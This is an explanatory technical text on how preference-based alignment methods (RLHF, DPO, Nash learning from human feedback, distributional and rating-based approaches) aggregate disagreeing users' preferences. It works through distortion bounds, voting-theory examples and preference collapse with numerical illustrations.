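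*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) also observes that DPO's training signal for a pair of answers depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, so the signal can weaken before the policy ranks the preferred answer higher. Suppose the reference policy makes the losing answer e⁶⁰ times as probable as the winner, which is possible for long texts, and training has reduced this to e²⁰. With λ = 0.1, the signal has fallen from 50% of its maximum to 1.8%, although the model still overwhelmingly favours the answer that people rejected. This is partly intended, since a KL penalty is supposed to keep the model near its starting point. But an answer that most users prefer can stay practically unavailable to them if the reference policy almost never gives it.

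Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of his course that developers of reasoning models have often dropped this penalty from reinforcement learning, and that newer forms of regularisation instead limit drift from the model that generated the samples. Much of that training rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem, so disagreement between people matters less.

PPO on comparisons between the reference model's own samples is close to the case in which Oko and colleagues find a loss of order β, particularly if the developer clips rewards. DPO on a dataset of answers from other sources is closer to the mismatch that Gölz and colleagues use, but their largest losses also arise only if the model's own answers almost always lose to those in the dataset, a small group of users cares far more than the rest about which of the dataset's answers they get, and the model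 is almost incapable of imitating the better ones. A small model trained on answers from much stronger models might meet the first condition. It would be very unlikely to meet the last, since fine-tuning on preferred answers, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend, teaches the model to produce them.

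## Nash learning from human feedback

In the three-response example, RLHF ranked b above a because no set of rewards could match all three win rates. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method, NLHF, that doesn't use rewards. The developer estimates how often users prefer each response to every other, then looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average.

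### A game between two policies

The win rate of one policy against another is the chance that a random user prefers a response drawn from the first to a response drawn from the second:

P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(x) π′(y) p(x ≻ y)

with the sum running over all pairs of responses. Imagine two players who each choose a policy within the KL limit. The first earns P(π ≻ π′) and the second earns P(π′ ≻ π), which is 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The NLHF policy is the choice that does best against the strongest reply:

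π_N = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all allowed π′, of P(π ≻ π′)

If both players choose π_N, neither can gain by switching, so π_N is a Nash equilibrium. The second player is a mathematical device for requiring that no alternative policy beats π_N.

IPO, a one-step method, also maximises a win rate, but against responses drawn from the fixed comparison distribution μ. In NLHF the opponent can change, so how comparisons are sampled no longer determines which responses count as good.

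With a KL penalty instead of a limit, the first player's score is P(π ≻ π′) − λ KL(π ‖ π₀) + λ KL(π′ ‖ π₀). Munos and colleagues prove that this version of the game has exactly one equilibrium.

### Why the answer may be a mixture

If one response beats every other, and the policy is free to leave the reference policy, NLHF always gives that response. But there may be no such response. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which three people rank three colours:

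| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | red | green | blue |
| Second | blue | red | green |
| Third | green | blue | red |

Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. A policy that always says "red" therefore loses two to one to a policy that always says "green", and policies that always say "blue" or "green" each lose to another colour by the same margin. A policy that gives each colour a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent, so it is the solution. The cycle remains with noisy choices. If each person values the colours at 1, 0.5 and 0, then at β = 4.6 each colour beats the next 61% of the time instead of 67%, and the equal mixture is still the solution.

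When the margins differ, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose people always choose what they prefer, and people like Ana make up 34% of the population and the other two types 33% each. NLHF then gives red 34%, green 34% and blue 32% of the time. If Ana's type falls to 32% and the others rise to 34%, the mixture becomes 32% red, 32% green and 36% blue. If all three colours are equally common in the comparisons, the same shift changes the Borda winner from red to green. Munos and colleagues give another example in which a tiny change in the population can completely change what RLHF gives but changes the Nash mixture only slightly.

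Without a KL limit, the solution is a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which Halpern and colleagues trace to Germain Kreweras in the 1960s and Peter Fishburn in 1984. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats on average. Maura-Rivero and colleagues favour it partly because Brandl and Brandt proved that it is the only probabilistic rule that meets a version of Kenneth Arrow's conditions for fair voting. Arrow had proved that dictatorship is the only rule for combining rankings that can satisfy his original conditions.

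NLHF has the attractive property that adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the total probability of that answer, but adding a near-copy can. Suppose 50.1% of users prefer a to b, so NLHF always gives a. Now add a′, a paraphrase of a that 60% of users like slightly better than a. Almost everyone ranks a and a′ next to each other, but 0.2% of users rank b between them, so 50.1% prefer b to a′. The majority preferences now form a cycle, and if people choose without error, NLHF gives b about 98% of the time. This overrules no clear majority, since a and b were almost tied, but nearly every user now gets a different answer because of a paraphrase.

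### The guarantee

Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF has the lowest distortion any method can guarantee from one comparison per user. The proof has two steps.

The first step is to show that π_N wins at least half the time against any allowed policy. We write v for its lowest win rate. The policies within a KL limit form a closed convex set, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies, and it doesn't matter which player chooses first. Both players have the same options, so if the first can secure v, the second can too. Their win rates add up to 1, which leaves the first with 1 − v. Therefore v = 1 − v, so v = 1/2.

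Now let π* be the allowed policy with the highest average utility. It is one of the possible opponents, so P(π_N ≻ π*) is at least 1/2. The second step applies the linearisation lemma, averaged over responses x from π_N and y from π*:

0 ≤ P(π_N ≻ π*) − 1/2 ≤ S·A(π_N) − s·A(π*)

and therefore

A(π*) / A(π_N) ≤ S/s

This is 2.34 at β = 4.6, which matches the loss that no method can avoid.

The proof doesn't use the comparison distribution, which affects how many comparisons of each pair the developer collects but not the true win rate of x against y. The reference policy and the KL limit matter only because they determine which policies are allowed, and Gölz and colleagues note that any other closed convex limit would also work. The S/s guarantee also covers the penalty version when the benchmark is the best policy no further from the reference than the trained one.

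The argument tolerates some error. If the trained policy wins only 1/2 − ε of its comparisons with π*, the same inequality gives

A(π) ≥ (s/S)·A(π*) − ε/S

At β = 4.6, falling short by five percentage points lowers the guaranteed average utility by at most 0.044, so the developer doesn't need to solve the game exactly.

### The example that defeats RLHF

In the three-response example at β = 5, the KL limit in effect narrows the choice to a and b, and RLHF picks b because of how each does against c.

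Under NLHF, the contest between a and b decides the matter. Response a wins 71% of the time, so a policy that gives a with probability q beats one that gives it with probability r by

P − 1/2 = 0.209 × (q − r)

Raising *q* helps against every opponent, so NLHF always gives *a*. Users then get an average of 0.194, the highest the limit allows, compared with 0.030 under RLHF.

NLHF also does well if c has a slightly higher reference probability. When that probability is 10⁻¹⁰ and τ = log 2, NLHF outputs a with a probability of about 99.8%. Average utility is 0.194, compared with 0.137 under RLHF and about 0.195 for the best allowed policy.

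NLHF also corrects the failure in which RLHF without a KL limit left users worse off by a factor of 2.85. In that population, the best response beats both alternatives in pairwise comparisons, so NLHF always gives it.

### Computing the policy

For a short list of responses with known win rates and no KL limit, a linear program finds the solution. A language model has too many possible responses for that, so the developer first trains a preference model. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes this model as taking a prompt and two responses and predicting the probability that an annotator prefers the first. The developer fits it by maximum likelihood to the same comparisons that RLHF uses. Because the model scores pairs, it can represent cyclic preferences.

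The second stage is to find the equilibrium. Repeatedly training the policy to beat its latest version may not reach it. In the colour example, green beats red, blue beats green and red beats blue, so the policy could cycle forever. In many such methods the average of all the policies along the way does converge, but a developer can't easily store and run hundreds of versions of a large model.

Munos and colleagues' solution is an algorithm called Nash-MD, where MD stands for mirror descent. At each step, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy:

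mixₜ(x) ∝ πₜ(x)^(1 − ηλ) × π₀(x)^(ηλ)

πₜ₊₁(x) ∝ mixₜ(x) × exp(η p(x ≻ mixₜ))

Here η is the step size, p(x ≻ mixₜ) is the win rate of x against responses from the mixture, and ∝ means the developer rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The second line makes a response more probable the more often it beats the mixture's responses. The pull towards the reference policy stops the circling, so the latest policy converges and the developer can discard the earlier ones.

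In the earlier choice between a and b, the reference policy gives each response 50% of the time, and λ is again 0.1. At the recommended first step size, η = 10, the opponent is the reference policy. Response a wins 60.5% of its comparisons against it and b wins 39.5%, so the odds of a against b become exp(10 × 0.209), or about 8 to 1. The policy now produces response a 89% of the time, which is already the solution for this λ. With more than two possible responses, the win rates change as the opponent changes, and the algorithm needs more steps.

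Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps the remaining KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(λ²(T + 1)), where λ is the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 8,000 steps, and a weaker penalty requires more. The theorem assumes a finite list of responses and exact win rates, so it doesn't cover the neural-network version.

That version works much like PPO. For each prompt, the developer samples one response y from the current policy and another, y′, from the opponent. The preference model estimates p(y ≻ y′), and training raises or lowers the probability of y in proportion to

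p(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − λ log(π(y)/π₀(y))

NLHF compares responses in pairs, whereas PPO scores each one on its own, so NLHF has to generate about twice as much text for the same number of training examples, and its preference model has to read two responses at a time. Drawing from the mixture also requires word probabilities from both the current and the reference model. PPO usually trains an extra network to predict the expected reward, but NLHF uses the number 1/2 instead. Self-play is simpler still, because the current policy generates both responses.

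### What the experiments measured

Munos and colleagues tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with Google's PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best Nash-MD model trained against an opponent close to its current policy, with a weight of 0.125 on the initial model. The judge preferred its summaries to those of the RLHF model 59.8% of the time. Self-play did about as well as RLHF, at 48.9%. A model trained only to beat the fixed initial model won 14.8% of its comparisons with RLHF, which suggests that it matters a good deal that the opponent improves during training.

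Munos and colleagues warn against concluding from this that Nash learning is better than RLHF, because the reward model and the preference model may differ in quality and they didn't tune the methods thoroughly. Evaluation by a single AI judge also can't show how a method handles disagreement between people.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested how PPO and self-play handle disagreement. They trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on 2,048 synthetic choices between colours. In the first test, two people in five ranked red first, green second and blue last, and the other three ranked blue first, red second and green last. PPO produced a model that answered "red" almost every time, while self-play produced one that answered "blue", the majority's favourite. When the researchers removed green from the options, the answer under PPO changed to "blue", and the answer under self-play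 remained "blue". When preferences among the three colours formed a cycle, the PPO model answered "green", and the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time.

These results match the theory closely and show that a real language model can learn a maximal lottery when there are only three possible answers. But Maura-Rivero and colleagues judge success by whether the majority gets its way, not by average utility. Suppose each person values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0. If the second choice is worth 0.5, red averages 0.7 and blue averages 0.6, so PPO gave the better answer by that standard. Blue is better only if the second choice is worth less than a third of the first.

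Neither experiment measures average utility under RLHF and NLHF. Brodkey and colleagues come closer by using people's ratings of four coffees, which show how much each person likes each one. They simulated one comparison per person for training and tested the result on held-out ratings. For the worst-served group, NLHF had a mean distortion of 1.28, so the best single policy for that group would have given it 28% more utility. That is a modest loss, but choosing among four coffees is very different from choosing among a language model's possible answers.

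Newer work adds more algorithms for the same game. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) cites several, including iterative Nash policy optimisation and an extragradient method meant to converge better. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) empirically studies another, direct Nash optimisation. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies Nash learning to image generators and describes an extension to more than two players. A better algorithm may bring a model closer to the equilibrium, but it doesn't reduce the equilibrium's distortion.

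### Populations where RLHF does better

The guarantee limits how badly NLHF can do, but it doesn't imply that NLHF beats RLHF on any particular population. With only two responses, both methods favour the one people prefer more often. In the earlier example with x and y, both produce a policy that gives y, the worse response on average, if it isn't constrained to stay close to the reference policy.

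Adding one more response to that example makes RLHF the better method. The new response, z, appeals somewhat to the minority, and β is still 4.6:

| Share of users | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.15 |

Response y still narrowly beats x, and it beats z 53% of the time, so NLHF always gives y, the worst of the three for users. But x beats z 62% of the time. If the three responses are equally common in the comparisons, the Borda scores are 0.54 for x, 0.51 for y and 0.45 for z, so RLHF without a KL limit always gives x. Users benefit more than twice as much from RLHF as from NLHF.

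NLHF does worse here because, once y has beaten both x and z, it doesn't use how convincingly x beats z. That evidence happens to help in this population, but in the earlier examples where RLHF failed, evidence from third responses was misleading. There is no general reason to expect such evidence to help or to mislead, so a developer can't tell from the theory alone which method will do better on a typical prompt.

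NLHF's guarantee holds even under a tight KL limit with badly matched comparisons, where RLHF's loss can grow exponentially with β. Developers who only have comparisons from other models therefore have the strongest reason to consider NLHF. When annotators compare the reference policy's own answers, NLHF's advantage is smaller, and switching from IPO to NLHF improves the guarantee by at most a factor of two.

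### Pairs that annotators seldom compare

NLHF depends on data showing that a beats b, but in the three-response example only about one sampled pair in 11,500 compares the two. A hundred thousand comparisons would include about nine such pairs, and a majority of nine choices would favour the wrong response about 9% of the time. Ten thousand comparisons would probably include one or none. The guarantee holds for any comparison distribution only if the developer has enough data on every pair, and the finite-sample version by Gölz and colleagues weakens quickly when some responses are rare.

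In practice, a preference model fills the gaps by generalising from similar pairs. Munos and colleagues argue that it should depend less than a reward model on how the responses were sampled, because it estimates the same quantity whichever policy produced them. They concede that this holds exactly only with perfect models and unlimited data. If the preference model's error in the win rate of π_N against π* is at most five percentage points, the loss in guaranteed utility is the 0.044 calculated above. But the error could be much larger if the preference model has seen almost no comparisons between the language model's own answers.

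The obvious remedy is to collect comparisons that involve responses the allowed policies are likely to give. Brodkey and colleagues do this by including a response from the current policy in every pair. Their method has the same guarantee as NLHF when everybody belongs to a single group. Choosing pairs this way makes the number of comparisons required by their bound grow with the number of responses instead of the number of pairs, so 100 responses require a fiftieth as many comparisons.

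Munos and colleagues see another practical advantage of preference models when a developer collects data in rounds. A reward model depends on the mix of responses it was trained on, so it needs refitting when that mix changes. The developer can keep the same preference model and update it with the new comparisons.

### Leaving the answer to chance

With a mixture, two people who ask the same question may get different answers by chance. This seems harmless for favourite colours, but it may be hard to justify when two parents ask how strictly to discipline a child and one gets the answer the other would have preferred.

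Ordinary language models already vary their answers because they sample them, and RLHF with a KL penalty keeps some of the reference policy's randomness. Under NLHF, however, the solution can be a mixture even when the policy could always give a single response. This happens only when, for every response, a majority of choices favour some other available one. If users have equal claims, giving each of three answers a third of the time is arguably fairer than giving everybody one answer determined by random variation in training, as happened when PPO settled on green.

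The randomness also has value for average utility, because NLHF's distortion for large β is below the minimum that Alipour and Goyal proved for rules that pick a single winner from rounded win rates. A developer who wanted consistent answers could draw one response at random from the mixture and give it to everyone. The expected average utility before the draw would be the same, but a bad draw would affect every user who asked that question.

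However, choosing answers at random does not match them to people. In the colour example, Ana is as likely to get green, her last choice, as red, her first. NLHF could do better only with information about who was asking.

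## What more information about each user can recover

The proof that every method can lose a factor of 2.34 at β = 4.6 assumes that each user makes one anonymous comparison. A developer who collects more information about each user can sometimes learn what the win rates don't show. The earlier example with x and y is a good test of this, because RLHF, DPO and NLHF all favour y, although x is worth more than twice as much to the average user.

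They can't do better because other populations produce the same win rate. The first row below is the original example, and the other two are populations that nobody could tell apart from it using single comparisons:

| Population | Average utility of x minus that of y | Users who pick x when asked once | Users who pick x both times when asked twice | Users who pick x every time when asked three times |
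|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% prefer x by 1, 70% prefer y by 0.2 | +0.16 | 49.6% | 35.1% | 30.7% |
| 30.6% prefer y by 1, 69.4% prefer x by 0.196 | −0.17 | 49.6% | 35.1% | 24.9% |
| Everyone prefers y by 0.003 | −0.003 | 49.6% | 24.6% | 12.2% |

### Several answers from one person

The last two columns assume that when a user compares x with y twice, the first answer doesn't affect the second. If users differ, someone who picked x once is more likely to pick it again, whereas if everyone is alike, the first answer doesn't help predict the second. A correlation between one person's answers is therefore evidence that users disagree.

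However, two answers don't show which side has more at stake, so the first two populations still look identical. A developer needs a third answer to learn that x is better in one population and y in the other.

A user who picks x with probability p picks it k times in a row with probability pᵏ, so k answers per user give the averages of p, p², …, pᵏ across users. If there are K types of user, the first 2K − 1 of these averages determine every type's p and its share of the population, so the developer needs three answers per person for two types and nineteen for ten. Each type's utility gap is then log(p/(1 − p))/β.

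This takes a lot of data. Separating 30.7% from 24.9% by two standard errors requires about 250 users answering three times each, all for one pair of responses to one prompt. People also remember their earlier answers. If every user repeated their first answer, 49.6% would pick x three times in all three populations, and the developer would wrongly conclude that everybody had strong views.

The method must also use the extra information to pick x, even though a narrow majority of choices go against it. The lower bound still applies to methods that never favour a response that loses every contest.

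### Three options instead of two

Asking about different pairs avoids the memory problem but requires the developer to model how the answers relate. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume that each response has known features and that each user's utility is a weighted sum of them. They ask when a developer can recover the distribution of these weights across users from the data, without labels for users' types.

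One comparison per user isn't enough to distinguish a strongly divided population from an indifferent one, even with infinitely many users. Suppose half the users have some set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite weights. Every comparison then splits evenly, however strongly people feel, just as it would if everyone were indifferent.

Asking each user to pick one of three responses can distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one when pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose half the users value three responses at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the other half value them at 1, 0.5 and 0. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50, as it would if all users were indifferent. But when users see all three responses at β = 4.6, only 9% pick the response valued at 0.5, compared with a third of users in an indifferent population.

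A series expansion shows why the third option helps. Suppose there is one feature, the options are spaced t apart on it, and a user's weight, multiplied by β, is b. Then

P(higher of two) = 1/2 + t·E[b]/4 − t³·E[b³]/48 + …

P(middle of three) = 1/3 − t²·E[b²]/9 + …

where E is the average over users. Pairs reveal only the averages of odd powers of b, which are zero when opposite tastes cancel out. The middle option reveals the average of b², which measures how strongly people feel in either direction.

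The general theorem comes from a 2012 paper by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues. It requires at least three options, features that vary enough (including cases where they are all close to zero), user tastes that are unrelated to which responses the user sees, and a distribution of weights without extremely heavy tails. One list of three responses to one prompt would not satisfy these conditions. Halpern and colleagues report that two pairwise comparisons per annotator can also identify the types under mild structural conditions.

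However, a developer doesn't need to identify the types to maximise average utility. The average weight E[b] appears in the first line above, so in this linear model one comparison per user can reveal which response is best on average, if the responses compared differ only slightly. In the x and y example, a response one tenth of the way from y to x changes each user's utility by a tenth of the gap. It beats y 51.8% of the time, which correctly indicates that x is better on average. The curve σ is almost straight over such short distances, so these comparisons hardly under-count strong preferences.

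This doesn't contradict the proof that some loss is unavoidable, because that proof lets utilities take any values, with no features connecting them. It also takes about 3,150 comparisons for 51.8% to be two standard errors above an even split, and utilities have to change in proportion to the features, which is often unrealistic. For example, a chatbot that only hints at the Pell Grant doesn't give a low-income student a tenth of the benefit of explaining it.

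Chidambaram and colleagues analyse a third option, which is to learn each user's weights from many comparisons. This requires at least as many sufficiently different comparisons from each user as the reward model has features, so a model with 4,000 features would need at least 4,000 comparisons per user.

They tested one pick from three against one pick from two in a simulation with three artificial personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each simulated user chose once among short self-descriptions. An algorithm called EM-DPO alternated between estimating how likely each user was to belong to each type and training one policy per type with DPO, giving each user's choices a weight that reflected those estimates. The table shows how often the best of the resulting policies ranked the choices of each personality correctly:

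| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, one policy | 53% | 51% | 67% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 52% | 55% | 65% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| DPO with the true types known | 76% | 77% | 71% |

The third option helped the two opposing types, as the theory predicts, but most of the gap to known types remained. The last row also used a large amount of data, so it is closer to an upper bound than a fair comparison.

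In a second simulation, based on opinion polls from four countries, each user answered 32 two-option questions. The extra information barely improved accuracy, which averaged about 73.5% across the countries for EM-DPO and 73.0% for ordinary DPO. Chidambaram and colleagues emphasise that EM-DPO achieved larger reward margins, but a margin measures only how far apart the model scores two answers.

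### Knowing who gave which answer

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, start by asking how far the pooled reward is from the average reward. Measure rewards as β times utility, and let D be the average gap in reward between two responses and V its variance across users. A Taylor expansion gives

win rate ≈ σ(D) + ½ σ″(D) V

Ordinary reward fitting leaves out the second term. Solving for the gap that it reports gives approximately

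pooled gap ≈ D − ½ V tanh(D/2)

so disagreement shrinks the gap between two responses. If half the users have a gap of 0.5 and half a gap of 1.5, D is 1 and the pooled gap is 0.94, which is a small error. In the x and y example D is 0.74, but V is 6.4 and the pooled gap is −0.014. The approximation is poor with such a large variance, but it does predict the change of sign.

The error changes rankings because it differs between pairs. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, three equally common types of user read summaries. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short. The third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but DPO ranks medium first.

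They also looked for this problem in Pew Research Center surveys, estimating rewards for political groups from their answers. For a question about buying an electric car, the Borda score ranked first an option that was only the second or third choice of each group, while the average reward favoured a different one. Changing how often each option appears in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the 1,519 questions, and the top option for 136. This is some evidence that the problem occurs outside invented examples, though survey options are not chatbot answers and the groups' rewards are estimates.

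Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can learn the average-reward ranking from anonymous comparisons. Methods that minimise a sum of losses over such data also can't consistently estimate V, so the developer can't calculate the correction.

Linking two choices by the same person is enough to estimate V. The developer trains a second model to predict how often one person would make both choices. When both choices are on the same pair, the model predicts the frequency in the table's column for users asked twice. Subtracting the square of the win rate from this frequency gives the variance of users' choice probabilities, and dividing that variance by the squared slope of σ gives an estimate of V. Annotators don't have to answer the same question twice if the model generalises well from other pairs.

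One simulation had 40 possible answers arranged in a circle and three types of user. Ordinary DPO favoured a compromise answer, while the corrected version moved towards the two answers with the highest average reward. A stronger correction than the theory recommends worked even better.

But the correction can't reliably make the loss favour x when it should. The first two populations in the table have the same win rate and pick x twice equally often, so the corrected loss is the same for both. Whichever response it favours will be wrong for one of them.

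#### When every type labels every pair

Suppose instead that one representative of each type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues prove that DPO can then find the policy with the best average reward, less the usual KL penalty, if it uses only the pairs on which everybody agrees. Write dᵢ for type i's gap in reward between x and y. The odds that type i picks x are exp(dᵢ), so the odds that everyone picks x rather than everyone picking y are

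exp(d₁) × exp(d₂) × … = exp(d₁ + d₂ + …)

The unanimous cases therefore reveal the sum of the gaps, and dividing by the number of types gives the average. No approximation is involved.

The method assumes that all types are equally common, so for x and y we can use a panel of ten people, three who prefer x and seven who prefer y. When all ten make the same choice, they pick x 99.9% of the time. But they agree only about once in 6,750 attempts, so one usable data point requires about 67,500 choices.

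A loss is consistent if minimising it is guaranteed to reach the right policy with enough data. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, no consistent loss can also use the disagreements if it depends on a pair only through the probabilities that the trained and reference policies give it. A direct method like DPO must therefore either discard every disagreement or give up consistency.

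To test the unanimity method, researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF with artificial labels from three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The method raised DPO's agreement with the true average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%, and a reward model's from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, the researchers made the labels by redrawing the three types' choices for each pair until all three agreed. The gain is real, but the comparison doesn't count the answers that were discarded.

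The practical solution is to fit a separate reward for each type, average the rewards, relabel the comparisons using the average, and run DPO on the relabelled data. For x and y, the minority's choices give a reward gap of 4.6 in favour of x, and the majority's give −0.92. Weighted by the groups' shares, the average gap is 0.74, so x has the higher average reward. This method uses every comparison, and a few hundred would be enough for this pair. The developer has to know each annotator's type, perhaps from a questionnaire, and train and store several reward models. If people with the same label disagree strongly among themselves, the original problem recurs within each group.

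### A spread of scores for each response

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs no labels. It gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. To predict a comparison between two responses, it draws a score for each. One version fits the distribution's mean and variance, and another fits a probability for each of a set of score levels.

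Anonymous data can contain signs of such a spread when there are several responses. In the earlier example, 60% of users preferred a to b and 60% preferred a to c, although 90% preferred b to c. If everyone agreed about a, it should do much better against c than against b. The data easily fit a distribution that places a above both b and c with probability 0.6 and below both with probability 0.4. They still don't show how far above or below, and average utility depends on those distances. With only x and y, the data don't contain even this sign, since a wide spread and a narrow one can both produce a win rate of 49.6%.

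Siththaranjan and colleagues used the method mainly to detect a problem and act cautiously. They report that judging each answer by the low end of its score distribution made their reward model less likely to prefer the harmful answer in the jailbreak test. This caution makes sense when the low scores come from a safety standard. But it doesn't generally raise average utility, because it penalises any response that a minority loves and the rest dislike.

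Later methods differ in what they model as a distribution. Shirali and colleagues describe a method by Li and colleagues (2024) that trains the reward model to match the distribution of people's preferences. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), MixDPO learns a distribution of how sensitive people's choices are to differences between responses, which relaxes the assumption that everyone has the same β. Halpern and colleagues discuss fitting a small set of rewards that together reproduce the observed win rates. All of these can represent disagreement better than a single reward can. But many different sets of rewards produce the same win rates, so any definite answer these methods give from anonymous choices must depend partly on the model's assumptions.

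### Asking how much people care

Numerical ratings would solve the problem if they were accurate. A developer could average everyone's ratings of each response and train the policy on the averages, without knowing each user's type. The average rating would be 0.30 for x and 0.14 for y, so training would favour x.

Random errors in ratings do little harm because they cancel out in the average. If each rating had an error with a standard deviation of 0.3, having about 75 people rate both responses would put the average difference two standard errors above zero. This takes far fewer people and answers than asking 250 people the same question three times.

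Systematic differences in how people use the scale are more serious. A rater who adds 0.2 to everything does no harm, since both responses rise equally, but one who spreads their ratings further apart gets more influence. If the 70% who slightly prefer y rated it at 0.5 instead of 0.2, y would average 0.35 and win. Rescaling each person's ratings to run from 0 to 1 makes this worse here, because both groups' preferences become gaps of 1, so the ratings work like ordinary votes.

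Even unlimited comparisons have a similar weakness, because a careful annotator's choices can look the same as those of someone with more at stake. Comparisons also leave the zero point of each person's reward scale unknown. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for this reason, comparisons can determine a ranking only if it is based on a weighted sum of individual rewards. This includes ranking by average reward, but not by the reward of the worst-off person, which depends on where each person's scale starts.

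Ratings also give people a reason to exaggerate, since someone who slightly prefers y can help it by giving it full marks. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* gives a method that removes this incentive by reducing each person's preference on each question to a vote for one side. But this discards the strength of preference that ratings were supposed to supply.

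Some methods make more limited use of preference strength. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) develops two versions of DPO that add ratings to the choices, extends them to data with some ratings missing, and tests them with noisy ratings. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* describes work on HelpSteer2-Preference that uses annotators' stated preference strength to adjust the weight of a comparison or the gap that the reward model aims for. According to the paper's own analysis, differences in response length can distort the fitted scale even when preferences are equally strong. These methods could help a single reward reflect how much people care, but they still rely on different annotators meaning the same thing by "much better".

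A developer could also record how long people take to choose, which costs almost nothing. Halpern and colleagues note that response times can indicate how strong a preference is, which the choice alone doesn't show. Someone who finds two answers almost equally good may hesitate, while someone with a lot at stake chooses quickly. Reading speed and the length of the answers also affect the time, so a slow choice is weak evidence on its own.

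A simpler change is to let annotators say that they have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that an even split can come from lasting differences between people, from near-ties that a forced choice hides, or from both. Many "no preference" answers about x and y would suggest the third population in the table, where choosing the wrong response makes the average user worse off by only 0.003. Few such answers would suggest one of the first two, where the loss is at least 0.16, but the developer would still need to find out which side cared more.

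## What a good average does for groups

Even when training achieves the highest possible average utility, some users may get nothing. In the earlier example from Brodkey and colleagues, two equal groups have opposite favourites. A policy that treats all users alike averages 1/2, even if it gives one group everything and the other nothing, while a policy that receives each user's group as input averages 1.

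When the groups differ in size, maximising average utility favours the larger one. Suppose users ask for a dinner recipe, and 70% of them eat meat and value a chicken recipe at 1 and a lentil recipe at 0, while the other 30% are vegetarians with the opposite values. The single policy with the highest average utility always suggests chicken. Its average utility is 0.7 and its distortion is 1, the best possible, but the vegetarians get 0. NLHF's guarantee covers only the population average, and it also always suggests chicken if it is allowed to move far enough from the reference policy.

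### How a minority's answer disappears

At β = 4.6, chicken wins 69.6% of comparisons, so its fitted reward is 0.83 higher than that of lentils. If the reference policy suggests each recipe half the time and the KL weight λ is 1, the RLHF-trained model suggests lentils 30.4% of the time, which is close to the vegetarians' share of users. With λ = 0.1, it suggests lentils about once in 4,000 answers. If λ stays at 1 but the reference policy suggests lentils only 10% of the time, the trained model suggests them 4.6% of the time.

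Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme form of this problem "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. It can occur even when the reward model is perfect, because the trained policy is proportional to π₀(x) exp(r(x)/λ). The policy reproduces the split of opinion in the rewards only if λ is 1 and the reference policy π₀ gives every response the same probability. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with other divergences of the same general type doesn't remove the problem.

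The two causes affect minorities differently. A small λ always hurts the less popular answer, while the reference policy can help or hurt it. If the reference policy suggested lentils 90% of the time, the trained model would still suggest them 80% of the time at λ = 1.

Xiao and colleagues looked for collapse in practice by sampling pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and calculating how probable each response was relative to the other. The reference models often gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that response length is partly responsible. If each token has a probability of one half, an answer that is 20 tokens longer is about a million times less probable, and even a 99–1 preference for it can't offset that.

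This is only weak evidence that minority opinions vanish, since the same opinion can be worded in a huge number of ways. A particular lentil recipe may be a million times less probable than a particular chicken recipe even if the model suggests lentils a third of the time. A better test would group responses by what they recommend.

#### A penalty that reproduces the split

As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one that depends only on the trained policy:

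maximise E[r(x) − log π(x)]

The average of −log π(x) is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. The optimal policy is proportional to exp(r(x)), so the recipe model suggests lentils 30.4% of the time regardless of the reference policy. This is provably the only penalty with this property, apart from terms that don't affect the solution. Such matching is proposed only for prompts that have no single correct answer.

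The new penalty produced gibberish when applied directly to language. OPT-1.3B chooses from 50,272 tokens at each step, so almost all the strings it could write are nonsense, and each gets some probability. The model's perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability the model gives to each token it writes. Xiao and colleagues therefore used the new penalty only where the reference policy's probability was above a threshold, and kept the KL penalty elsewhere.

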